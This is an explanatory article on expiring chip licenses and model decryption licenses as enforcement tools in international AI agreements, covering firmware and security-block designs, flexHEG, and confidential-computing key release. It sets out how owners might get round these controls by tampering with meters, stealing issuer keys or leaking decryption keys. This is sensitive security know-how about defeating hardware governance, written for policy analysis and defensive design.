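# Expiring decryption and chip licenses as an enforcement tool in AI agreements

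## What expiring licenses are and why refusing one works as a switch

An expiring license is a digital permission that an AI chip or model needs to operate, and that runs out unless someone renews it. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how to build such licenses into chips and models. Some want the parties to an international AI agreement to enforce it by declining to renew the licenses.

Suppose a country has joined such an agreement and has a data center with 10,000 AI chips. Each chip has a license for thirty days of work at full load, last renewed on 1 March. Some days before the end of the month, each chip generates a fresh random number, and the operator sends the numbers abroad to request a signed renewal for each chip. If the renewals arrive, the chips keep working without a pause. If they don't, the chips stop on 31 March, without anyone having to enter the building or cut its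 power. The operator could make the license last until the end of April by running the chips at half load, since in most published designs a license covers an amount of work rather than a number of days.

The *issuer* is the party that renews the license, and may be a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states. A license's *lapse* is the moment it runs out without being renewed.

### Weights, signatures and approved firmware

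AI companies train and run their models on *accelerators*, processors built for the arithmetic this requires, such as Nvidia's H100. Training produces a file of *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a readable copy of that file and enough accelerators can run the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for controlling AI through hardware because data and algorithms spread easily around the world, whereas accelerators are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make.

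Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, which makes stolen weights useless without the key. A digital signature instead proves who wrote a message. The signer signs with a private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it, but the public key cannot produce a signature. A chip that carries the public key therefore does not need to keep it secret. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an attacker who takes such a chip apart finds no secret to extract.

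Two further features already exist on commercial chips. *Secure boot* means that a chip starts only firmware (its lowest layer of software) signed by an approved party. Without it, an owner could load firmware that skips the license check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Apple's phones, which use a related safeguard to keep out unauthorized applications. *Attestation* is a signed report from a device stating what hardware and software it is running. Google uses a check of this kind to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 has both features and that they rely on keys Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture.

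The parts are ordinary, but CNAS warns that chip makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. A government with its own data center is such an attacker.

### What each kind of license can stop

A *chip license* is a signed message that lets one chip do a set amount of work. When it lapses, everything on that chip stops, whether the owner was training a new model, serving an old one or simulating the weather. Some designs only slow the chip. In the version that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND published in 2024, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. Other terms for this are "operating license" and "offline licensing."

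A *decryption license* gives a device temporary access to the key it needs to decrypt and run one particular model. When the license expires, that model stops running, but the chips remain free for other work. Fist (2024) points to an early model-specific lock. In November 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated how the security module of an ordinary Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model.

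Chip licenses and decryption licenses fail in different cases. A chip license works even against a model the issuer has never heard of, because it stops the chips the model runs on. But it can't stop a model whose owner has already moved the weights to chips without a license check. A decryption license can shut off one dangerous system without affecting civilian computing, but only while no readable copy of the weights exists. If a readable copy leaks, it can run on any unrestricted chip, whether or not the issuer refuses the license.

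An *export license* is a different thing, a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-headquartered buyers. An exporter who ships without the license breaks the law, but the chip still works normally.

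CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Legal control had ended at the first delivery. If the chips had required a chip license, that license would have needed renewing in China too, and an issuer who learned of the diversion could have let it lapse. CNAS's January 2024 report had already suggested tying such a license to the terms of the export license.

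### Why the switch has to be an expiry

If the issuer tries to halt a chip remotely by sending a stop command, the chip's owner can block it. The owner runs the network and can filter the traffic, unplug the cable or put the machines in a shielded room. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a license that expires is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch. Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches adds the case of chips in unknown locations with no internet connection, and uses the old engineering term "deadman's switch" for a mechanism that halts unless someone keeps it going.

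A chip that relies on a stop command runs by default, so the owner can keep it running by blocking the command, which is easy. A chip with an expiring license halts by default. To keep it running, the owner needs a new license, and producing a valid one requires the issuer's private key. If the owner blocks the channel to the issuer, the chips stop when their licenses expire. The owner can't reuse last month's license because each request carries a *nonce*, a number used once, and a reply to an old nonce fails the check.

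This reasoning is sound only for attacks on the communication channel. It assumes that the owner cannot remove the check from the chip, freeze the counter that uses up the license, or steal the issuer's key, which Petrie notes would let a thief generate unlimited valid licenses. Expiry blocks the easiest way around the switch but leaves these harder ones, so enforcement then depends on hardware security.

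The drawback of expiry is that a refusal stops the chips only after a delay, and much of the politics of these schemes follows from that delay. An issuer cannot take back a license it has already granted, because doing so would require a stop command, which the owner could block. A refusal therefore takes effect only after the chip has used up its *allowance*, the work or time left on its current license. The *exposure window* is the longest time a party can keep running its chips after the issuer decides to refuse. In the data center above, an issuer who discovers a violation on 2 March has to wait 29 days for the chips to stop, or longer if the operator slows them down.

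The other drawback is that a chip halts whether the issuer has refused a license, gone bankrupt or lost its connection. Petrie writes that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys. He recommends storing backups of the keys in scattered locations and making licenses last long enough (days, for example) to restore contact by satellite or even by carrying storage devices back and forth. With a stop command, a lost connection would instead leave the chips running.

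Expiring licenses are for hardware and weights in someone else's possession, which is the usual situation between states. A party that owns the computers doesn't need them to cut off access. A cloud company, for example, can suspend a customer's account.

### From export controls to flexHEG

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers brought the idea into the AI policy debate with a January 2024 CNAS report. They proposed a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data center AI chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its operating license were up to date. They compared the license to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The near-term purpose was to enforce US export controls, with international agreements as a later use. Kulp and colleagues at RAND then described offline licensing as a combination of the license itself, a meter that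 tracks the chip's work, and a throttle that acts when the licensed amount is used up. In April 2024, Petrie argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a firmware update could add a minimal version to existing chips within a year if they had certain common security features.

The most developed version for use between states is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, an idea David "davidad" Dalrymple originated. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already contains its two basic requirements, that nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gave an interim account, and a three-part report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention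 Agency followed in April 2025.

A flexHEG device puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller computer, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key the device uses to sign its reports. The circuit can optionally also blow microscopic fuses that disable the accelerator. The design would be open source so that rival governments could each inspect it. Petrie and colleagues want the device to serve in place of a neutral inspector because they think it is extremely difficult to find an institution that all major powers would trust in that role.

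A flexHEG could do much without a switch, such as certify that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train and reveal nothing more. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where such proofs are hard to get any other way. Licenses are an optional feature. An authority could require one for any use of the chip, or only for particular actions such as very large training runs. A valid license might need to be signed by one government, any one of several, a majority, or all of them.

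To limit the issuer's power, a device without a valid license could fall back to a *baseline ruleset*, a set of rules that always allows certain computations, such as those on a small cluster or those that run a model the authorities have approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues liken this to a bill of rights. They acknowledge that nobody can reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open permanently.

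A flexHEG can contain a switch even if nobody calls it a license. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chip by withholding them. Similarly, if a device must regularly prove its location by exchanging signals with a trusted server, the server's operator can shut the device down by not answering. Petrie and colleagues also describe a case in which a leading developer's model would run, locked, on another state's devices, and the developer could not revoke access. Tamper-proof hardware can thus support either permanent or expiring access, and the parties would have to choose between them.

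### Nothing of the kind is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty uses expiring licenses, and no AI chip on the market is known to need one to run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which include a kill switch or offline licensing. Ansari's April 2026 survey places hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor.

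Current US policy is moving toward tracking chips, a more modest aim than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defense bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, under which the Commerce Department would choose among options such as on-site audits and location signals and would have a year to impose the requirement. Under that wording, a chip found in a forbidden country could keep working.

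Even tracking mandates have met resistance. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry them out. On 30 November, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reported the company's own new limits on foreign sales.

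The delay weakens any later scheme. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari, citing the same authors, adds another four years before enough of the world's chips would have it. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues observe that manufacturers are making accelerators without such mechanisms in growing numbers. Unless a firmware update can add the mechanisms, those chips will work until they wear out, whatever a license issuer decides.

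## How a chip license is issued, counted down and renewed

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a license check that a firmware update could deliver quickly. Petrie accepted that an attacker with expensive equipment might get past it. His 2025 paper on embedded off-switches describes a design that is harder to defeat but slower to deploy, because it spreads thousands of small locks across the chip and so works only on new hardware.

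### A license as a signed file

In the firmware design, a license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, a license number, and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a chip's circuits. The issuer signs the file with its private key.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, about the clock speed of an H100, it would last 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days of continuous running.

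1. The chip powers up, and secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. The issuer's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would spoil the manufacturer's signature.
2. The firmware looks for an unused license in memory that keeps its contents without power. It checks that the license names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches the issuer's public key.
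3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computing until the owner loads a valid one.
4. If a license passes, the chip records its number and then adds its cycles to the allowance.
5. While the chip runs, the allowance falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the number first, so an owner who cuts the power before the step finishes loses the license and can't load it again. Petrie would also let the chip store several licenses, so that it moves from one to the next without a pause, but a party refused new licenses could then keep using the chip until the stored ones ran out.

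The owner applies for licenses by sending the chips' IDs to the issuer through a web portal or by email. Before signing, the issuer can ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If an inspector later finds some chips missing, the issuer can stop signing licenses for those IDs alone. Petrie would let manufacturers deliver the signed files from their existing servers but not decide who gets a license, since a company might approve one just to avoid the bad publicity of denying it. A data center with 10,000 chips would need about 1,500 licenses a day if each were like the one in his example.

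The chips never have to be online, because someone can carry the license files in by hand. Nvidia already licenses its software in a similar way. A customer can run a license server in its own data center with no connection to Nvidia, download licenses from Nvidia's portal and load them manually. However, that system does not lock the chip itself.

### Remembering used licenses

Without a record of which licenses it had used, a chip would accept the same one forever. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to keep this record because an owner could copy the memory's contents, use up a license and then write the old contents back. Signing the record would not help, since the old record has a valid signature too.

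Petrie suggests recording licenses in eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn but nobody can restore. Chips with rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware, already need permanent memory like this to store the lowest version they will accept. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each license burned one fuse, a chip with 100 unused fuses could accept 100 licenses, which at 6.8 days each would last less than two years. To cover five years, each license would have to run for at least 18 days. The memory on existing chips may therefore limit how short a license can be.

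A chip without suitable memory could send the issuer a new nonce each time it starts, so it would not need to store a record of past licenses. But the owner would then have to reach the issuer after every restart.

In the basic firmware design, too, switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current license, because the chip keeps the remaining allowance in memory that loses its contents without power.

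### What the meter counts

A license could also limit quantities other than clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from Kulp and colleagues' RAND report that includes elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations, and data moved to memory or between chips. Counting arithmetic operations measures the matrix multiplication that makes up most AI computing, while counting data moved between chips helps identify jobs that run on many chips at once, such as training a large model. Energy and clock cycles only show how heavily the chip is being used.

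Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because their count closely tracks time in use, which is easy to write rules about. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or running a weather simulation. Petrie accepts this limitation because his aim is only to switch chips on or off.

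The choice of meter also affects how long a party can keep running its chips after it is refused a renewal. With a cycle meter, an operator can stretch a license by slowing the clock, but a chip that idles at full clock speed may keep using its allowance. The 2025 design counts operations, so an idle chip uses none of its allowance. A party that expected a refusal could leave its chips switched on and idle, and save nearly the whole allowance for later. Preventing that would take a calendar time limit, which requires a clock on the chip that the owner can't stop or set back.

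Part of the metering hardware already exists. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, notes that the H100 tracks its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and data traffic. He considers these counters the weakest basis for a license against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Kulp and colleagues recommend reading several meters and comparing them. Petrie adds that a mismatch would need a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, because otherwise an owner could keep trying to tamper until one attempt went unnoticed.

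### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design depends on a single check, and anyone who defeats it controls the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead places thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each requiring its own license.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up, so the chip can't compute until the owner gets licenses from the issuer. Each block generates a nonce, and a small controller on the chip collects the nonces for the owner to send to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for each nonce, and the controller passes each license to the block that generated the nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The owner and the controller only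 carry messages, so neither has to be trustworthy.

Each block also does a small task that the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or steering packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that task.

The blocks are small. The largest part is the circuit that checks signatures, which engineers have built with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget "appears tight" once designers add detectors for induced errors and protection against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a chip's secrets from its power use or electromagnetic emissions. This matters less for the main design, because its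 blocks hold no secret for a side-channel attack to find and would take up only 1% of the chip even at twice the size. Petrie does say that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

#### Could an old license ever fit a new request?

The nonces are 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. An owner who saved every past license could reuse one only if some block generated the same nonce again. Petrie estimates the chance of a repeat at about 10⁻²⁵ for each new nonce, assuming 36 × 10¹² past licenses.

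His footnote multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and five years of 365 days. The correct product is 3.65 × 10¹², a tenth of the printed figure. The printed total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses when estimating chip area. The smaller total lowers the chance to about 10⁻²⁶, so his conclusion still holds.

Even a persistent attacker would be very unlikely to get a match. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each generated a fresh nonce in every block, every second, for a year, the chance of even one match would be about 3 in 100 million, using the larger total of past licenses. That match would unlock one block on one chip. This estimate assumes that the random numbers are truly random. An attacker who could bias them would have better odds, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

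#### Why many locks help the defender

Petrie argues that a chip with many locks favors the defender, because an attacker has to disable the locks one at a time without breaking the working circuits next to them. In computer security the defender usually has the harder job, since an attacker needs only one way in.

Suppose an attacker can disable any given block with a 99.9% chance of doing no damage. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 blocks, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would have to start again on each new chip.

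The number of blocks an attacker has to defeat is less clear. Petrie writes in his introduction that it is all of them, but later that it is a majority. The number depends on whether a program can avoid the parts of the chip that no longer work. He proposes auditing the layout to make sure that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. Ten thousand identical blocks would share any design flaw, and a thief with the issuer's private key could unlock them all. Petrie therefore wants to mix several kinds of block on each chip. Some would replace the random number with the block's own ID and a count of past licenses, which the block would keep by burning a fuse for each license. Daily licenses for five years would take about 2,000 fuses. Others would share a secret key with the issuer, in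 case quantum computers break the usual signature methods, although an attacker could then try to extract that key from the chip.

One kind of block uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy. Each request names 50 of those bits, and the license consists of their values. After five years and about 100 licenses, the owner would have seen at most half of the secret and would have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits in the next license. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations takes about a year.

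#### What the blocks cost the honest owner

A faulty block can stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk as they do for the many other components on a chip.

Renewal also involves sending more data. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for a data center with 10,000 chips. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a design with closer to 1,000 blocks. He expects even that much outgoing data could worry operators of isolated data centers, who may fear the messages conceal other information.

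At two licenses per block per day, the issuer would need to produce 200 million signatures a day for the same data center, or about 2,300 a second. Officials could not review them one by one, so the issuer would approve an operator or a list of chips, and software would do the signing. To refuse licenses, the issuer would withdraw the operator's approval or take the chips off the list.

### When the license runs out

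When its license runs out, a chip with Petrie's firmware stops computing and reports that it needs a license. A chip with security blocks would instead stop one part at a time, because each block counts its own operations. The busiest block would use up its license first, and its part of the chip would stop working while the rest kept running. Any calculation that used that part would go wrong, so the operator would have to renew before the busiest block ran out.

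Under the RAND scheme's throttle to 1%, a data center with 10,000 lapsed chips would keep the computing power of about 100. An operator whose renewal is merely late could probably still test the machines and save work in progress. But a country with a million lapsed chips would keep the equivalent of 10,000, and any model already in the chips' memory could keep running slowly because the throttle would not erase it. O'Gara and colleagues mention the narrower option of restricting a single function, such as memory transfers. They also call for research into how an owner might get around such limits on current chips.

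Intel On Demand is the nearest commercial precedent for chip licenses. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes two kinds of license under the program. Customers could pay once to unlock a server processor's dormant circuits permanently, or pay according to use, an arrangement close in form to a chip license. Intel's documentation also describes an attestation service that authenticates the hardware and verifies its firmware.

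Unlike an off-switch, On Demand withheld only some extra functions from customers who didn't pay, and the processor otherwise worked. Customers still disliked it, and according to Tom's Hardware their main complaint was that the processors they had bought already contained the circuits. Intel archived the program's code in November 2025 and removed most of its documents from the company's website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature existed on the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon processors but is missing from Xeon 6. A large chipmaker could therefore build and sell a licensing system of this kind, but it is unclear how many customers used it. The program is also little evidence of how secure such a system would be, because a state trying to restart its AI program would have far more reason to break in than On Demand's customers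 did.

### Weak points and published countermeasures

Petrie's two papers list possible attacks along with defenses. The table groups them by the part of the system that fails.

| Weak point | What could go wrong | Published countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The owner loads altered firmware, or an old version without the license check | Secure boot, and a version counter that only goes up |
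| License file | The owner reuses a license or copies it to other chips | Permanent record of used licenses, or a fresh nonce each time; a chip ID that is very hard to change |
| Meter | The owner disturbs the wiring so that the chip undercounts | Several meters, with loss of the allowance if they disagree |
| Check and halt | Programs avoid the moments when the chip checks its allowance, or the owner disables the halt | Checks tied to operations that occur constantly; in new chips, locks on every path |
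| Circuits | An attacker causes errors with voltage or lasers, or edits the circuits | Thousands of separate blocks, checks at random times, and lock circuits placed right beside working ones |
| Manufacturing | Someone adds a hidden bypass during design or production | Audits of the design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Signature method | New mathematics or quantum computers make forgery possible | Several different methods on each chip |
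| Issuer's key | A thief signs licenses at will | Several required signers, and separate keys for different batches of chips |

Some of these defenses are much weaker than others. Petrie offers no general remedy for an owner who disables the halt in the firmware design, and writes that the defense will depend on the implementation. He also considers meter tampering hard to prevent. If a firmware release has a flaw, an owner who never updates can exploit it for as long as the chip works. The security module that CNAS (2024) proposed would prevent this, but it requires new hardware. An employee of the manufacturer could sign doctored firmware, and secure boot would accept it as genuine.

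Petrie's 2025 design is mainly aimed at a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case, but an international agreement has to plan for it. Ansari expects even states to find it uneconomic to edit thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried about a state that gets a hidden bypass into the design or the factory, where it would spread through a whole production run. Redundancy would not help, because every block could contain the same bypass.

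Ansari also contrasts Petrie's scattered locks with flexHEG's enclosed processor. The enclosure concentrates the defenses in one place, but scattered locks avoid its single point of failure. Ansari prefers the enclosure for international verification. A manufacturer could use both, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the additional protections for his blocks.

### How close the designs are to working

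In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept for the firmware design in three months and a sturdier version in six. He called the estimate rough because the details of AI chips are not public. He thought the firmware would probably be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a license check doesn't need to recognize what kind of program is running. He estimated two to four years for secure hardware, citing CNAS.

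More than two and a half years later, no chipmaker has announced either version. Ansari's survey from April 2026 rates the main parts separately:

- He puts meters on the chip and licenses that the chip itself enforces in the same "requires R&D" category as off-switches.
- Remote attestation with periodic renewal is "near-term" if it builds on commercial security features. A version that could withstand a state with physical access still requires R&D.
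- Remote disabling requires R&D on the technical side and is "speculative" politically, because of objections about sovereignty.
- A requirement that several parties cryptographically approve a training run is "speculative," the lowest rating.

These ratings are based on published work, so they would not reflect unpublished work inside a chip company. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

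Chipmakers have said little in public. Foster says Nvidia gave him a private assurance, but it covers only tracking. According to Newsroom America, he said the company's representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Signal-based tracking and licensing share some requirements, such as firmware that the owner can't replace. But a chip that can report its location still lacks a meter to count down its license and a way to stop the chip when the license runs out.

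The timetable for the more ambitious hardware has also slipped. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG report, argued that the device would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027, which is now weeks away.

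Once the firmware is finished, owners would still have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update, or that the United States could make it a condition of favorable treatment in future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also tie it to the warranty. An owner who doesn't need those benefits, and whose government doesn't require the update, can decline it and keep using the chips without a license. An agreement between states could require installation. Attestation reports would then have to show that each chip has the new firmware and can no longer load the old version.

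## How a model's decryption key can be made to expire

A decryption license could run largely on equipment that data centers already buy, whereas a chip license depends on a check that no chipmaker has yet announced. The decryption license would rely mainly on *confidential computing*, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Companies use it to run private models on other people's servers. An issuer could use it to release a model's key for one day at a time.

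### From encrypted file to erased key

Suppose an agreement allows a country to run a restricted foreign model on 1,000 servers. The developer generates a *data key*, a random 256-bit number, and encrypts the weights with it. The country can download the encrypted file and copy it freely, because the file is useless without the key. Each server then goes through these steps:

1. The server starts an approved program in protected memory. The program generates a nonce and a new pair of keys, and the private key never leaves that memory.
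2. The server sends the issuer an attestation report containing the program's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents), the new public key and a second nonce, supplied by the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that a genuine device signed the report, that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program, and that the agreement still entitles this server to the model.
4. The issuer encrypts the data key with the server's public key, adds the server's nonce and a period such as 24 hours, and signs the message.
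5. The server decrypts the data key inside protected memory, uses it to decrypt the weights, and runs the model.
6. Before the period ends, the server requests another release with a new nonce. If none arrives in time, the program erases the data key and the decrypted weights.

Existing systems already do most of what an expiring key requires. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a service that runs customers' work on strangers' machines. A "key broker" sends each machine's report to Intel for verification, compares the machine's software with recorded values, and only then releases the key to the machine's encrypted disk. If the check fails, the machine doesn't start. Other participants in the network keep confirming that each machine is still in its protected state, which is close to a renewal.

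*Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in devices outside data centers, shows how to lock a key to one device. The developer sends the message *B* = Encrypt(*pk*, *k* ‖ *H*), where *pk* is the device's public key, *k* is the data key, *H* is the fingerprint of the approved application, and ‖ joins *k* and *H*. Only the private key fused into the device's chip can decrypt the message. A secure part of the chip then checks that the application requesting the key matches *H*, so forwarding the message to another device or program does not reveal the key.

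*EigenAI* (2026) presents a service that already includes the erasing step, though not on a schedule. Several key holders each keep one share of a key and give that share only to a machine that passes attestation. The machine assembles the key in memory that loses its contents without power, and erases the key when the job is done. A treaty version would erase it when the period ends.

On an ordinary accelerator, step 6 has to erase the weights as well as the key, because the decrypted weights stay in memory while the model runs. Deleting only the key would leave the model working until the next restart. *Tessera*'s layout avoids this problem by keeping the weights encrypted in main memory. A circuit decrypts them as they stream into the processor, so the model can't continue without the key.

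### Why an expired key still works

The data key expires when the approved program follows a rule to erase its own copy. The encryption has no time limit, so anyone who extracts the key before then can decrypt the file indefinitely. Saved copies of the decrypted weights also remain usable without the key.

Decryption licenses have a weakness that chip licenses don't. The owner's servers hold the decryption key until the license lapses, so the owner could have kept a copy. Renewing a chip license takes a new signature, which the owner has never had.

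An attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal a model, Aarne and Petrie point out. Defeating Petrie's chip with thousands of locks is harder because the attacker has to get past most or all of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the key at some point, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and adding servers raises it.

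Protected memory has leaked before. Ansari calls the record of SGX, an earlier Intel system, "cautionary," and lists several attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. An attacker who extracted a server's attestation key could do even more damage, because an unprotected computer could then pass the issuer's check and receive a data key that it would never erase.

#### Changing the key every month

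If the developer encrypts the weights under a new key each month, an operator who kept March's file and extracted March's key still has the model in April. The old file doesn't change when the new one appears, and both contain the same weights.

A new key does help in narrower cases. It stops a thief who has the old key but never saved the old file. If the developer also updates the model, a leaked copy gradually falls behind the current version, although it remains as dangerous as it was when it leaked. However, every site has to download the whole model again each month. The developer could avoid this by leaving the encrypted weights unchanged and re-encrypting only the data key, but then a thief's copy of the data key would open the current file too.

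Expiry can't take back answers a model has already given. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in *Verification for International AI Governance* how a developer could train one model on another's output, and they expect this to be very difficult to test for. A country that expected to be refused renewal could collect such output while it still had access.

### Measuring 24 hours on someone else's machine

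The server has to measure its license period while its owner controls its power, its network connection and the room it sits in. Designers can use a clock, a counter or a nonce to measure the period, and the owner has a different way to attack each one.

If the server has a clock, the key can be released with an expiry date and time. But the owner may be able to set the clock back or cut its power. The server could instead get the time in signed messages from a trusted source, but the owner can delay them. A message stamped noon that arrives at 6 p.m. proves only that it is noon or later, so a server that sets its time by the message will be six hours behind.

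A counter measures work instead of time. For example, the approved program might allow a million answers each time the key is released. As with chip licenses that count operations, an owner could save the allowance by leaving the model idle. Restarting the server doesn't restore the allowance, because it also wipes the key and the old nonce. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory should also fail, because confidential computing hardware is supposed to detect replayed memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

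A nonce proves that the issuer's reply came after the server's request, but not how long after. This matters if the license period starts when the reply arrives. With a 24-hour license, an operator could request a release at hour 5, hold back the reply until hour 24, and run the model until hour 48. To prevent this, the server can start counting when it generates the nonce, so that delaying the reply only shortens the license. The server could also require a fresh reply every few minutes, but then any network failure would stop the model.

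The most practical combination is probably a nonce to show that the key release is new and a hardware timer to measure the license period. The owner could then avoid expiry only by interfering with the timer. A timer that runs 10% slow would extend a 24-hour license to 26.7 hours, which hardly matters, but one that stops would make the license permanent. Driving the timer and the computing circuits from the same clock would help, since an owner who stopped the timer's clock would also stop the computing circuits. Asad and Grunseid found a usable hardware timer on Nvidia's B200 accelerator, although confidential mode disables the usual timing function to prevent leaks. Their benchmark did not examine whether an owner could tamper with the timer.

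### A refusal at hour 6

Suppose all 1,000 servers receive a decryption key at hour 0 that expires after 24 hours. At hour 6, the issuer learns of a violation and decides to refuse renewal. The servers keep running the model for the next 18 hours. Shortly before hour 24 they request renewal and receive none, and at hour 24 each one erases its key and weights. By then the operator has had 18,000 server-hours of use since the decision.

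In practice, an operator might spread its renewals over the day. At hour 6 its servers would have between 0 and 24 hours left to run. Half would be off by hour 18, but the last would run until almost hour 30. The operator would get less total use, about 12,000 server-hours, but the exposure window would grow from 18 hours to 24. An issuer that wants every server off by hour 24 has to put the same deadline on every release, regardless of when it sends them.

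A server can recover quickly from a late renewal. Asad and Grunseid measured data moving into each accelerator's protected memory at about 10 gigabytes a second, so filling the 183 usable gigabytes of a B200 would take about 18 seconds. Attestation and start-up add some time that they did not measure.

If a single server leaked the data key before hour 24, the refusal would have very little effect. An operator with the key could decrypt the saved file, turn off confidential mode, and run the model on all 1,000 servers without the approved program. Confidential mode can be switched on or off on current hardware, and Asad and Grunseid ran the same server both ways to compare speeds.

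### What each license requires and disrupts

| | Chip license | Decryption license |
|---|---|---|
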